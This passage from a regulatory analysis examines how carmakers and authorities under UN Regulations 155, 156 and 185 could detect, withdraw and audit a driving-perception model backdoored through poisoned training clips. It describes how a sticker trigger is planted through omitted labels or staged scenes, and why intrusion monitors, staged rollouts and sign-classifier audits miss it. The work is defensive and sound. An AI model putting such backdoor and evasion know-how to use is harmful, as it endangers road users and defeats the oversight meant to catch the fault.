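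Investigators could also use the records if a car later failed to brake for a marked vehicle. They could search the signed clips for the same marking, group the matches by place, date and pseudonym, and identify every model trained on them. If the 200 clips came from a few roads in the same three weeks, they would be hard to attribute to ordinary labelling errors.

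## Finding and withdrawing a poisoned update

Signed records help investigators only after somebody suspects the model, and by then the update is in customers' cars. Whether anyone suspects it depends largely on the monitoring that Regulation 155 requires. Regulation 156 matters again when the maker wants to replace the model.

### Monitoring, response and reporting duties

Paragraph 7.2.2.2(g) of Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have processes to monitor for, detect and respond to cyber-attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and to assess whether its existing protections still work against new ones. Under 7.2.2.4, the monitoring must be continual, include cars after their first registration, and be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. It must also respect the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly regarding consent. The paragraph cites 1.3 for the privacy rule,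 but in the current text from the Official Journal of the European Union, that rule is in 1.2 and 1.3 concerns replacement parts. The reference is probably left over from an earlier numbering.

The table matches these duties with ISO/SAE 21434. The pairings come from the guidelines of the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport (2022), which follow the UN's interpretation document.

| Regulation 155 | Duty | Matching part of ISO/SAE 21434 |
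|---|---|---|
| 7.2.2.2(g) | Monitor, detect and respond | Most of clause 8; incident response in clause 13 |
| 7.2.2.2(h) | Provide data for analysing attacks | Clause 8, sorting information and evaluating events |
| 7.2.2.3 | Mitigate within a "reasonable timeframe" | Clause 8, managing vulnerabilities |
| 7.2.2.4 | Monitor continually, using vehicle data and logs | 8.3 monitoring, 8.4 event evaluation, 8.5 vulnerability analysis |
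| 7.3.7 | Detect and prevent attacks on the vehicle type; provide forensic data | Clause 8, sources of information and vulnerability analysis |
| 7.4 | Report at least once a year | None listed |

In the terms of ISO/SAE 21434, a driver's complaint that the car did not brake starts as cybersecurity information. It becomes a cybersecurity event if the maker's sorting criteria connect it with the perception model. Engineers then look for a weakness behind the event and ask whether an attacker could exploit it. If so, the weakness is a vulnerability, and they must manage it, if necessary through incident response and an update. But if the criteria cover only intrusions and published software flaws, the complaint will stay with customer service.

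These duties apply whether or not the maker can prove that somebody poisoned the data. Regulation 155 defines a vulnerability as a weakness of an asset or mitigation that a threat can exploit. A model that overlooks cars with a certain marking has such a weakness, even if it arose by accident, because anyone who knows the marking can exploit it. The duty to mitigate the weakness within a reasonable time should therefore begin as soon as the maker confirms the behaviour.

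Regulation 155 does not define "reasonable" in days. According to guidelines from the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport, the maker should set a deadline it can justify when it classifies the problem. Deadlines may vary by situation and should cover both deciding on a response and carrying it out. For a car that fails to brake, a maker could defend two days to reproduce the failure, a week to begin sending a replacement, and a separate, longer deadline for a clean retrained model. The guidelines also mention exercises as evidence that the procedures work. A maker could practise by withdrawing a harmless release from a few hundred test cars.

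The yearly report under 7.4.1 must cover the results of the monitoring, including relevant information on new attacks, and confirm that the maker's mitigations are still effective. In the running example, the poisoned model reaches the fleet in June 2027 and the first known failure occurs in August 2028. In January 2028, the maker could honestly report that it had found no attack. After the August failure, it should not wait until the next January to report, because 7.4.1 requires more frequent reports "if relevant". The maker also could no longer confirm that its check of labels against radar data was effective if the manipulated labels had passed that check.

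If the report or the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate. Under paragraph 6.11, withdrawal counts as a modification of the approvals that depend on the certificate, and the authority may withdraw those too. Regulation 156 is milder when a SUMS certificate expires, since existing approvals remain valid, according to the text on Glama.

### Why intrusion alarms stay silent

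A car's intrusion detection system looks for signs of tampering, such as unexpected messages on the internal network, repeated failed logins or software with the wrong hash. The poisoned model produces none of these. Its update package had a valid signature, and the hash of the installed file matches the maker's register.

When the car approaches a marked vehicle, the model sends the braking function a list of objects in the right format and at the right time, but with one object missing. The model would send the same list on an empty road, so the list triggers neither braking nor an error code. A blocked camera or a crashed program would be much easier to notice, because the car can detect that something has stopped working.

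To notice that its model has missed an object, the car needs another source of information, such as radar or the driver's reactions. The car could save a record whenever the driver brakes hard for something that the radar detects but the model does not. A fleet of 500,000 cars, each driving 40 km a day, covers 20 million km daily. If harmless disagreements of this kind occurred once in 100,000 km, the maker would receive 200 records of them a day. A small team could review those, particularly if software grouped records of similar-looking vehicles.

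An inattentive driver may not brake at all, so collisions also have to trigger a recording. The record should contain the camera images, the radar data, the object list and the hash of the model. Ordinary vehicle logs may contain little of this. The Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's examples of forensic data for paragraph 7.3.7 include log data, diagnostic error codes, information on the vehicle's operation and data from the maker's servers. The ministry also mentions a circular buffer, a log of fixed size that overwrites its oldest entries. Such a buffer works for a break-in that somebody discovers quickly, but a driver may complain weeks after a near miss. The car should therefore lock the record of such an event, or upload it with the owner's consent, before the buffer overwrites it.

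If the maker checks these records with an older model, that model must predate the manipulated clips, as in the tests before release. From July 2027, the previous month's model is too recent to meet this requirement.

Outside reports may arrive before any alarm. The Italian guidelines call for makers to investigate alerts from third parties, and they list social media as a possible source to monitor. A video of a car driving towards a stationary vehicle without slowing down would be better evidence of a perception problem than months of intrusion logs with no alerts.

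### What a staged rollout can find

A maker can limit the damage from a bad release by sending it to a small part of the fleet first. Neither Regulation requires this staged rollout, but Regulation 156 already requires the maker to identify the target vehicles for each update, so the maker can list only a few cars for the first stage.

Suppose the first stage has 5,000 cars, 1% of the fleet, which each drive 40 km a day for a week:

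$$5{,}000 \times 40\ \text{km} \times 7 = 1{,}400{,}000\ \text{km}$$

This is enough driving to reveal ordinary faults. A fault in the new model that appeared once in 100,000 km would occur about 14 times across the cars during the week.

A rare marking is different. Suppose marked vehicles also turn up by chance, because the attacker chose a sticker that some people already have, and a car meets one every 10 million km on average. The expected number of encounters in the first stage is 0.14, and the chance of at least one is

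$$1 - e^{-0.14} \approx 0.13 = 13\%$$

The cars would have to cover about 30 million km to have a 95% chance of meeting the marking at least once, which would take the 5,000 cars 150 days. The maker could instead put about 107,000 cars in the first stage and wait a week, but more than a fifth of the fleet would then be running a model the maker does not yet trust. After a full release, the 500,000 cars would meet the marking about twice a day.

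These figures assume that encounters with the sticker are spread evenly. If the sticker is from a local football club, nearly all encounters may happen in one city, and a first stage with no cars there would have almost no chance of including one.

A car can also encounter the marking without anyone noticing the failure. Most marked vehicles will be parked at the roadside or moving with the traffic, and the car will pass them without needing to brake. If one encounter in 1,000 required emergency braking, the chance of such a case in the first stage would be 0.014%, and even the full fleet would have fewer than one a year. The 13% is therefore realistic only if the cars record disagreements in normal driving.

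They could do this by running a trusted older model in the background and saving scenes in which only that model detects a vehicle in the car's path. This requires extra computing power, which some cars may not have, and an older model that recognises the marked vehicles.

If only the attacker can show the marking, the chance that a car encounters it during the rollout is close to zero, because the attacker can keep it off the road until the whole fleet has the update. An attacker who owns one of the cars could time this using the update information that Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to give users. A longer first stage would not solve this, because the attacker can wait longer too.

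A staged rollout is still worthwhile, because ordinary mistakes are much more common than attacks and the maker can stop the rollout after the first 5,000 cars. But a week without reported problems is no evidence against a backdoor of this kind, and a maker should not present it as evidence in its release file.

### Why the car's restoration function does not help

Once the maker has confirmed the failure, it will want to put an older model back into the cars. Paragraph 7.2.2.1.1 of Regulation 156 does not guarantee that it can. The paragraph requires that "in case of a failed or interrupted update" the car can either restore its systems to their previous version or enter a safe state.

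ICAT gives a power cut, a lost mobile connection and a defective control unit as examples of what a maker should plan for. The poisoned model installed completely without any of these problems, and the car reported the update as successful.

The Regulation's wording suggests that an update has not failed merely because it makes a car overlook other cars, though in everyday language it has. After an update is executed, meaning installed and activated, users must be able to learn whether it succeeded or failed. A failure in this sense has to be visible by then, but the marked car may not appear for another year. The 01 series of amendments, which concerns RXSWINs, probably left this unchanged.

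The paragraph also lets the maker put the vehicle into a safe state instead of restoring the old version. According to ICAT, a safe state is for cases where restoration is impossible or undesirable, and it may reduce what the vehicle can do. A car could therefore comply without keeping an old version.

Many cars keep one older version of their software to fall back on. In a common design, the car runs its software from one storage area and installs the next update in another, leaving the previous version in place. Suppose the maker releases a model every month and the poisoned model of June 2027 is release 41. By the end of August 2028, the car is running release 55 and has release 54 in the other storage area. If the manipulated clips stayed in the training set throughout, all fifteen releases from 41 to 55 were trained on them. The last model trained without them is release 40, which is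 now only in the maker's archive.

Going back to release 40 therefore requires a new update campaign, with the same compatibility check and approval assessment as any other release. Release 40 has never run with the other software of August 2028, and the current braking or planning software may expect types of object that the old model does not report. So a maker would be unwise to skip these steps on the grounds that an update under Regulation 156 upgrades software "to a new version".

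The maker should also test release 40 on the marking before sending it out. If an annotator omitted the boxes, release 40 probably detects marked vehicles. If the attacker staged scenes with a marking that already confused release 40, going back to it would not restore detection, and the maker would lose fifteen months of other improvements.

Switching off emergency braking until a better model is ready would be worse than leaving it on. The function already fails to brake for marked vehicles, so switching it off would only remove the protection against others. It would also disable a function defined in legislation, which the maker has to assess under paragraph 7.1.1.9. A temporary shutdown makes more sense for functions that steer the car or control its speed, because drivers who do this themselves are more likely to see the stationary car.

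### Going back without allowing downgrades

An attacker could save an old package that the maker signed, one with a known flaw, and send it to the car years later. Annex 5 of Regulation 155 lists this as entry 6.3, a replay attack that downgrades the software of a control unit or gateway. The listed mitigation, M10, is to verify the authenticity and integrity of messages, but the old package would pass both checks. The car also has to check that the package is current, typically by refusing any version number lower than the highest it has installed.

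This check would also refuse release 40 if the maker simply sent the original package again. There are three ways round the problem:

| Method | Effect on downgrade protection |
|---|---|
| Switch off the version check during the withdrawal | An attacker can install any old signed package in the meantime |
| Send a signed permission to go back to release 40 | Acceptable if it names the version and the car and soon expires; otherwise an attacker could reuse it |
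| Put the weights of release 40 in a new package, release 56 | The version number rises, so the check stays on |

The third method is the safest. The package gets a new hash and signature, but the weights file inside can remain identical to the old one. An auditor can compare the file's hash with the register and confirm that the maker went back to the model it named. The maker should keep the surrounding software up to date, because restoring all of it to the May 2027 version would bring back every security flaw fixed since then.

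The new number also protects the cars from the poisoned releases. Releases 41 to 55 still have valid signatures, so after the withdrawal an attacker may try to replay one of them to restore the backdoor. A car that has installed release 56 will refuse them all, but one that has been offline since July 2028 will still accept release 55, because its highest installed number is 54. The maker should therefore remove the poisoned packages from its servers and sign new instructions that exclude them, so that such a car goes directly to release 56 when it reconnects.

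An attacker might also try to block the withdrawal. Entry 13.1 in Annex 5 covers denial-of-service attacks that prevent the rollout of critical updates, and the mitigation includes recovery measures for the servers those updates depend on. The maker needs another way to deliver the package, for example through workshops.

### How long a withdrawal takes

A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how long an over-the-air fix can take even when the fault is easy to see. In late September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving round a stopped school bus. NHTSA, the American regulator, opened an investigation in October. By mid-November, about eight weeks after the video, Waymo had updated the affected cars. The recall it filed with NHTSA in December covered 3,067 vehicles.

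Other cases came before the one in the video. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the school year began in August, some of them after Waymo had told the district about software updates. A maker that withdraws a poisoned model should therefore confirm the result on the road by driving an updated car towards a dummy vehicle with the marking.

The fault was in how Waymo's cars behaved near school buses, and nobody has suggested that poisoned data caused it. A backdoor would probably take longer to discover. School buses are on the road every day, and some have cameras that record passing cars, but a vehicle marked to trigger a backdoor might appear only once, witnessed only by a driver who didn't understand what had happened. The fix could be quicker, because the old weights already exist, whereas Waymo had to develop new software.

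Waymo also operates its own cars, so it can update them without asking anyone, whereas a carmaker may need the owner's agreement. ICAT treats the user's permission as a prerequisite for an update under the Indian standard and expects the maker to record it, but users can give permission once for all future updates. European rules on consent may differ. Under either set of rules, some cars will be parked in garages without reception, and some owners will postpone the installation.

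Suppose that each week 60% of the cars still running a poisoned model install release 56:

| Weeks after the start | Cars still running a poisoned model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| 1 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 |
| 3 | 32,000 |
| 4 | 12,800 |

After a month, 12,800 cars would still overlook the marked vehicles, more than twice as many as were in the first stage of the rollout. The maker should therefore decide when to end the campaign by how many cars still need the update, and write to their owners. The message should say that the update is for safety, because an owner who reads "improved object detection" has little reason to install it quickly. Under Regulation 156, the information on an update's purpose "could" include this, but it doesn't have to.

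The authority can help find the remaining cars. Under paragraph 7.1.1.12, the maker must be able to give authorities its software register and list of target vehicles for stated purposes that include recalls. ICAT expects that list to identify each registered vehicle by its vehicle identification number. It also warns that the maker may know only a car's last reported configuration, because an owner or mechanic could have changed it since.

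### Removing the manipulated clips

Release 56 protects the cars from this marking only until the next retraining, because release 57 will learn from the 200 clips again if they remain in the training set. As soon as the maker confirms the backdoor, it should stop all training on the affected set and then trace the manipulated clips through its records.

The maker should keep the clips and their original labels because they are the main evidence of an attack. Paragraph 7.2.2.2(h) of Regulation 155 requires processes that provide data for analysing attacks. The maker can move a sealed copy to storage that the training software cannot read.

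If the attack worked by leaving boxes out of the labels, restoring the boxes may be better than removing the clips. Suppose the investigators find 180 of the 200 poisoned clips. If they delete those, the only examples of the marking left in the training set are the other 20, which all train the network to treat a marked car as open road. If they draw the missing boxes instead, the training set has nine correct examples for every wrong one, which should make the backdoor much harder to learn. No published experiment appears to have tested this on driving footage, so the maker would have to check the result. A clean-label attack involves no wrong labels to correct, so the maker has to remove the clips.

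The maker also needs to check copies of the clips and any other models trained on them. It may have made altered copies to enlarge its training set, or shared the originals with other companies. If it uses distillation, the large network used to train the smaller one may have learned the backdoor first, and retraining only the small network could then reintroduce it. The maker may also have trained its automatic labelling software on the clips.

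The cars' uploaded detections can reintroduce the error if the maker uses them as draft labels. For fifteen months, every car in the example would have reported open road where a marked vehicle stood. A new clip of such a vehicle, sent by an honest owner in 2028, could therefore arrive without a box around the vehicle, the same error that the attacker introduced in 2027. The maker should discard all detections produced by releases 41 to 55, including those sent after the withdrawal by cars that have not yet updated, and relabel the affected clips with software that predates the attack.

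## Auditing the retraining process

A careful manufacturer does nearly all of its work against manipulated clips inside the company. An approval authority learns about this work through documents, interviews and a few vehicle tests, and has to judge from these whether the manufacturer would notice an attack on its training data.

### What the authority can see and demand

Under Regulation 155, the authority looks closely when it assesses the CSMS, at least every three years, and when the maker applies for type approval. For type approval, paragraph 5.1.1 requires the authority to check documents to verify that the maker has collected security information through its supply chain, documented its risk assessment and test results, built suitable measures into the vehicle, and can detect attacks and log the data needed to investigate them. The sampled vehicle tests that follow would reveal the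 poisoned model only if the tester happened to use a marked vehicle, so the documents are the better place to look for it.

The labelling contractor falls under the supplier rules in paragraph 7.2.2.5, and paragraph 7.3.2 requires the maker to identify and manage supplier-related risks for each vehicle type. An auditor can therefore ask who draws the bounding boxes, what the contract says about security and how the maker checks the work. But the Regulation has no separate procedure for auditing the contractor, so the auditor depends on the information the maker can obtain from the contractor.

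Under paragraph 5.1.4, the authority's grounds for refusing approval include an inadequate risk assessment, missing protection, insufficient testing, and not having received enough information to assess the vehicle's security. The last of these is probably an auditor's strongest tool against a vague answer about training data, because the auditor doesn't have to prove that a control fails. But it works only while the maker is waiting for an approval.

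After approval, the authority verifies the maker's yearly report under paragraph 7.4.2 and can require the maker to remedy anything ineffective. It would hesitate to withdraw the CSMS certificate, and possibly several approvals with it, just because a maker could not adequately explain four odd clips, so in practice its power to require a remedy is likely to matter more.

Paragraph 5.3.1 requires the authority and its technical services to have staff with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment. It doesn't mention machine learning, so an examiner could be qualified under the Regulation without knowing that a correctly labelled training clip can be part of an attack.

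In September 2026 the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles adopted amendments on which authority issues the certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The associations of carmakers, suppliers and body builders had objected to having a single authority issue both the certificate and the approval, GlobalAutoRegs reports, because the same management system would then need two or three approvals. They also asked what would happen to a maker's other certificates if somebody challenged one of them. For fleet retraining, a single authority has an advantage, because the people who had audited the labelling would also read the vehicle's risk assessment. But a maker with approvals in three countries might have to explain the same labelling process three times.

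### What to ask for

The table lists evidence that an auditor could request about the retrained model in the running example. "Clear" means the paragraph requires the maker to have or show the item. "Arguable" means the maker could reasonably dispute the request.

| Evidence | Paragraph | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment entry for poisoned fleet data, with the points behind its rating | R155, 7.2.2.2(b) and 7.3.3 | Clear for tampering; arguable for staged scenes |
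| Security terms in the labelling contract and the maker's checks on the supplier | R155, 7.2.2.5 and 7.3.2 | Clear |
| Controls on who may change clips and labels | R155, 7.3.4 with Annex 5, M1 and M2 | Clear if the training servers count as back-end servers |
| Share of planted clips that the check of labels against radar caught | R155, 7.3.6 | Clear before type approval, if the maker lists the check as a security measure; arguable later |
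| Rules for passing odd clips from the data team to the security team | R155, 7.2.2.2(g) | Arguable |
| Reasons for deciding that the new weights did not affect an approval | R156, 7.1.1.8, 7.1.1.9 and 7.1.2.5 | Clear |
| Hashes of the approved systems' software, and the cars each update was meant for | R156, 7.1.1.12, 7.1.2.3 and 7.1.2.4 | Clear |
| The procedure for testing a retrained model | R156, 7.1.3.3 | Clear |
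| Test results for one release, including the vehicles it newly missed | R156, 7.1.2.5(i) | Arguable, since the paragraph requires only a confirmation |
| Signed list of the training clips and labels | R156, 7.1.3.1 | Arguable |
| Random sample of training clips with their labels | None | **No clear basis** |
| The weights, for the authority's own tests | None in either Regulation | **No clear basis** outside the EU |
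| A second model trained without one supplier's clips | None | **No clear basis** |

The EU is an exception for the weights because its general type-approval law, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, gives approval authorities and technical services access to the software and algorithms they consider necessary. Weights are software under Regulation 156, so this access should cover them. It is less clear that the law's wording covers the training clips.

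An auditor who does get access to the clips should not spend the time on a random sample. Of 1,000 clips drawn from the two million, the chance that even one is manipulated is

$$1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095 = 9.5\%$$

and a single missing box would look like an ordinary mistake. The list of vehicles that the new model has stopped detecting in the training clips is far richer. About one entry in 20 would show the marking, so an auditor could expect almost five marked cars among 100 random entries, which take less than two hours to review. The list is only "arguable" in the table, which is a pity, because unless the previous model also overlooked the marking, it's the item most worth having.

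A manufacturer and an approval authority can agree on such evidence even where the regulations don't require it. RDW, the Dutch approval authority, says it stays in contact with manufacturers that hold an EU exemption for new technology. This includes in-service reporting and an assessment of how software updates affect the exemption. A similar arrangement for retraining would suit a manufacturer that releases a perception model every month, since the two sides could agree once on what goes in each release file.

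### An audit of a traffic-sign classifier

ZF, a German car-parts supplier, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security tried a more specific kind of audit. In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (2023), Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues proposed 50 requirements for neural networks in vehicles. They started from existing safety and security standards, added what they thought was missing for AI, and graded each requirement by the safety levels of ISO 26262. An auditor checks some of the requirements by measurement and others by reading documents and code.

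They tried three requirements on one system, a traffic-sign assistant that only displays signs to the driver, which they chose from ten candidate uses. They rejected collision avoidance, the category that includes emergency braking, because it typically needs larger models and has fewer suitable public datasets. That's understandable for a first trial, but the results come from an easier case than the one in the running example. The researchers trained a standard image classifier on a public set of German signs with 43 classes and audited it themselves.

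The first requirement was that performance stay within an allowed worst-case error. The researchers set the minimum at 90% accuracy and chose heavy rain as the worst case. The classifier failed, with 79% accuracy on 2,580 images with simulated rain. It also failed when a digital attack altered the pixels, with 21% accuracy.

The researchers judged from the documentation and code that the second requirement, independent training, test and evaluation data, was met. They warn against putting images from one recording into different sets. The third requirement was that someone be able to explain the model's decisions. The researchers judged that this was met too, after heat maps for 60 images per class showed that the classifier relied mostly on the centre of the picture, where the sign's symbol is.

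Alagarswamy and colleagues conclude that Regulation 155 and ISO 26262 do not cover aspects specific to AI, and that no certification standard for vehicles did so at the time. They list data poisoning among the threats, but none of the three trials tested for it. The poisoned model in the running example could pass all three. Simulated rain would not expose the poisoning because the simulation contains no stickers. Even entirely separate training and test clips could have wrong labels from the same contractor. A heat map would reveal reliance on a marking only if the auditor had a picture of a marked vehicle.

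The first requirement could be adapted quite easily, however. The maker and the auditor would define "a stationary vehicle with an unfamiliar marking" as a worst case, agree on how many such vehicles the model may miss, and choose the markings together. The study is useful because each trial ended in a pass or a fail against a limit that someone had to justify beforehand. Regulation 155 requires no such limit for a retrained model's detections.

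### Regulation 185 on automated driving

UN Regulation No. 185 will give auditors more to work with for vehicles with automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while they are active. WP.29 adopted it in June 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to enter into force about a month later, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

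The regulation applies to passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and quadricycles with an automated driving system, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It does not cover emergency braking in a car that a person drives, so the running example would fall under it only if the car also had an automated driving mode. WP.29 adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries without type approval, such as the United States, can also use.

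The maker needs a safety management system, a third set of organisational processes alongside the CSMS and the SUMS. It covers the automated driving system's life cycle, and auditors assess it. The maker also has to combine simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.

Its main submission is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market, and contrasts with a single performance figure that every vehicle has to reach. For the running example, a safety case might claim that the system detects stationary vehicles regardless of what is stuck to them. The maker would divide this into smaller claims, for instance that the labels are correct and that the release tests would expose a backdoor, and attach evidence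 to each. An auditor can challenge any of these claims. If the auditor asks how the maker knows the labels are correct, the maker can reply that nothing in Regulation 156 requires it to answer. But if its safety case relies on the labels, its argument is incomplete without an answer.

The weakness is that the manufacturer chooses the claims. If it claims only that the system detects 99% of vehicles in representative traffic, the poisoned model satisfies that claim with genuine evidence. None of the published summaries of Regulation 185 mentions a requirement on training data. An auditor should check the full text before relying on the summaries, but would probably have to get access to the clips through the safety case and the life-cycle processes.

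After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report on them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the accompanying guidance contains report templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. The working party sent the guidance to WP.29 in November 2026, with adoption planned for March 2027. A collision with a marked vehicle should be reportable. Near misses are less certain to be reported, because the car may not register them.

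Some proposed safety indicators could have the same blind spot. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, tested on data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance separated crashes from normal driving well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, according to GlobalAutoRegs. But a distance calculated from the poisoned model's detections would leave out the marked vehicle, so the manufacturer should measure it with radar or another independent source.

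Work on a second version has begun, and the final drafts are due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission has suggested an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet and harmonised audits of the safety management system, both of which GlobalAutoRegs lists as candidate amendments. A recovery plan would help manufacturers withdraw a poisoned model. The United Kingdom has pointed out that some of the Regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them. Japan wants a discussion of end-to-end systems, in which one network does everything from perception to driving decisions, because investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

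### The AI group and a third management system

The UN's informal group on AI in vehicles is working on a text that would cover emergency braking as well. The draft, UNECE's *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists data poisoning as a risk, and the rest of its list is also useful to an auditor. It includes seven risks that concern the whole life cycle, among them poor documentation and traceability, weak governance, and processes that drift over time. In April the United Kingdom had proposed adding poor management of AI suppliers, ineffective control of changes, and a lack of independence between the people who develop a model and those who verify it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Risks like these could explain how a competent company might let through 200 clips with missing boxes.

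The members disagree about how far the document should go. Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements on datasets, test criteria and thresholds, and an analysis of risks that existing standards don't cover. AAPC, which represents American carmakers, asked for neutral statements of fact that don't pre-empt regulation, as GlobalAutoRegs reports. The original plan was best-practice guidance. According to UNECE's *AI informal group*, the revised terms of March 2026 instead call for a reference document with guiding questions and answers. The European Commission doubted that the new terms would still serve a number of countries, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Revisions on Terms of Reference of IWG on AI* (2026).

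The draft was unfinished in June 2026, and the group got another year. It now has to submit a formal document for WP.29's June 2027 session. Working documents are due twelve weeks ahead, so the group has to finish drafting by about the end of March. In August the group's leaders circulated a reworked structure, and GlobalAutoRegs lists meetings in Tokyo on 26–27 October, online on 24–25 November and in Washington in late January. No outcome of the October or November meeting appears to be public yet.

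For the Tokyo meeting, the Netherlands prepared a presentation on an AI management system. The system would complement the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates, and would cover the data life cycle, model development, verification and validation, change control, and monitoring in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would regulate AI through organisational processes, avoiding the need for product-specific test procedures and for re-approval of model updates.

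The data part is attractive because neither the CSMS nor the SUMS clearly covers the choice of clips or the correctness of labels. A requirement on the data life cycle could make several of the "arguable" entries in the evidence table clear. Avoiding re-approval is riskier. If the certified process has a flaw, such as a contractor who labels both the training and the test clips, the flaw affects every model and nobody outside the company examines any of them. An authority that accepts such a system should keep the right to pick a release and ask for its full test results.

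The proposal may also conflict with another document on AI in vehicles. Under that document, as summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, retraining produces a new version that must be verified, validated and assessed again before an update under Regulation 156. The two are compatible if the manufacturer does the assessment under a certified process, but they conflict if "re-assessment" means that the authority takes part.

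### How the EU AI Act reaches a car

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the one general law in this area that explicitly mentions data poisoning. Its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 15 does not apply directly to AI safety components in cars, although they could easily count as high-risk.

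For some products, such as toys and lifts, the AI Act's requirements apply alongside the product's own legislation. For others, including motor vehicles, Article 2(2) makes nearly all of the Act inapplicable and leaves the matter to sector law. The Act amends the EU's vehicle legislation so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, "into account" when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components. An auditor therefore cannot cite Article 15 against the maker in the running example. That duty would have to come from a future vehicle rule, and "take into account" leaves the Commission considerable freedom over what that rule requires on poisoned data.

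This is the structure of the 2024 text. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a maker should check Article 2(2) and the product lists in Annex I of the consolidated version before relying on the exclusion.

The European Union's existing requirements for approving the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles could include such a duty. Under them, the maker must supplement performance tests with documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk, and must set up a safety management system. If the Commission revises these requirements, it could add a paragraph on training data without waiting for the UN. A similar duty for emergency braking would need a different rule.

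### Whether auditors need a text about AI

People who think the present rules suffice can point to their breadth. Regulation 155 requires the maker to consider every relevant risk, and on the wide reading, Annex 5 covers even staged scenes. Slides from ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, list driver assistance, the CSMS and the SUMS among the areas where type approval already addresses some of the risks of AI, including manipulation and unauthorised access. A rule that sets a goal also goes out of date more slowly than a list of attacks. If the UN had listed the known poisoning attacks in 2021, the list would have missed the clean-label attacks on lidar and the poisoned video models that researchers described later, and some makers would have treated it as complete.

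The general duty to protect the vehicle in proportion to the risk also has a more practical advantage, which is that it is harder to satisfy with a weak control. A text about AI might name data poisoning and then recommend checksums as the remedy. A maker could then comply by using checksums, even though data from staged scenes would pass them.

However, the people who have to do the auditing say they lack the means. RDW told a Dutch engineering conference that there were no explicit rules for the use of AI, only open norms, and that no method for assessing it existed yet, though one was under development. The UK and Germany made a similar complaint on behalf of approval authorities generally in their proposal for the AI group. An open norm works if the examiner knows what a good answer looks like. Examiners have decades of experience with brakes, but with a training set of two million clips,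 one examiner might ask for the labelling contract and another might accept a sentence about access control, and both would have applied the Regulation correctly.

The evidence table supports the view that the present rules are enough to make a maker address poisoned fleet data, so an authority can ask about it now without waiting for a new text. The rules do not settle which evidence the maker must hand over, and the most informative items have the weakest legal basis. A short list of expected evidence in the interpretation documents for Regulations 155 and 156 would fix much of this. Examiners already use those documents, and the list would be quicker to write than requirements for a new management system.

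The authorities could test how much difference a separate AI text would make. They could prepare the file for a deliberately poisoned model, give it to several technical services without saying what is wrong with the model, and compare what each one asks for. If most of them requested the labelling checks and the list of newly missed vehicles under the present wording, the case for a separate text would be much weaker. If they asked mainly about signatures and server access, an audit under the present wording would be unlikely to catch a poisoned model with good paperwork.
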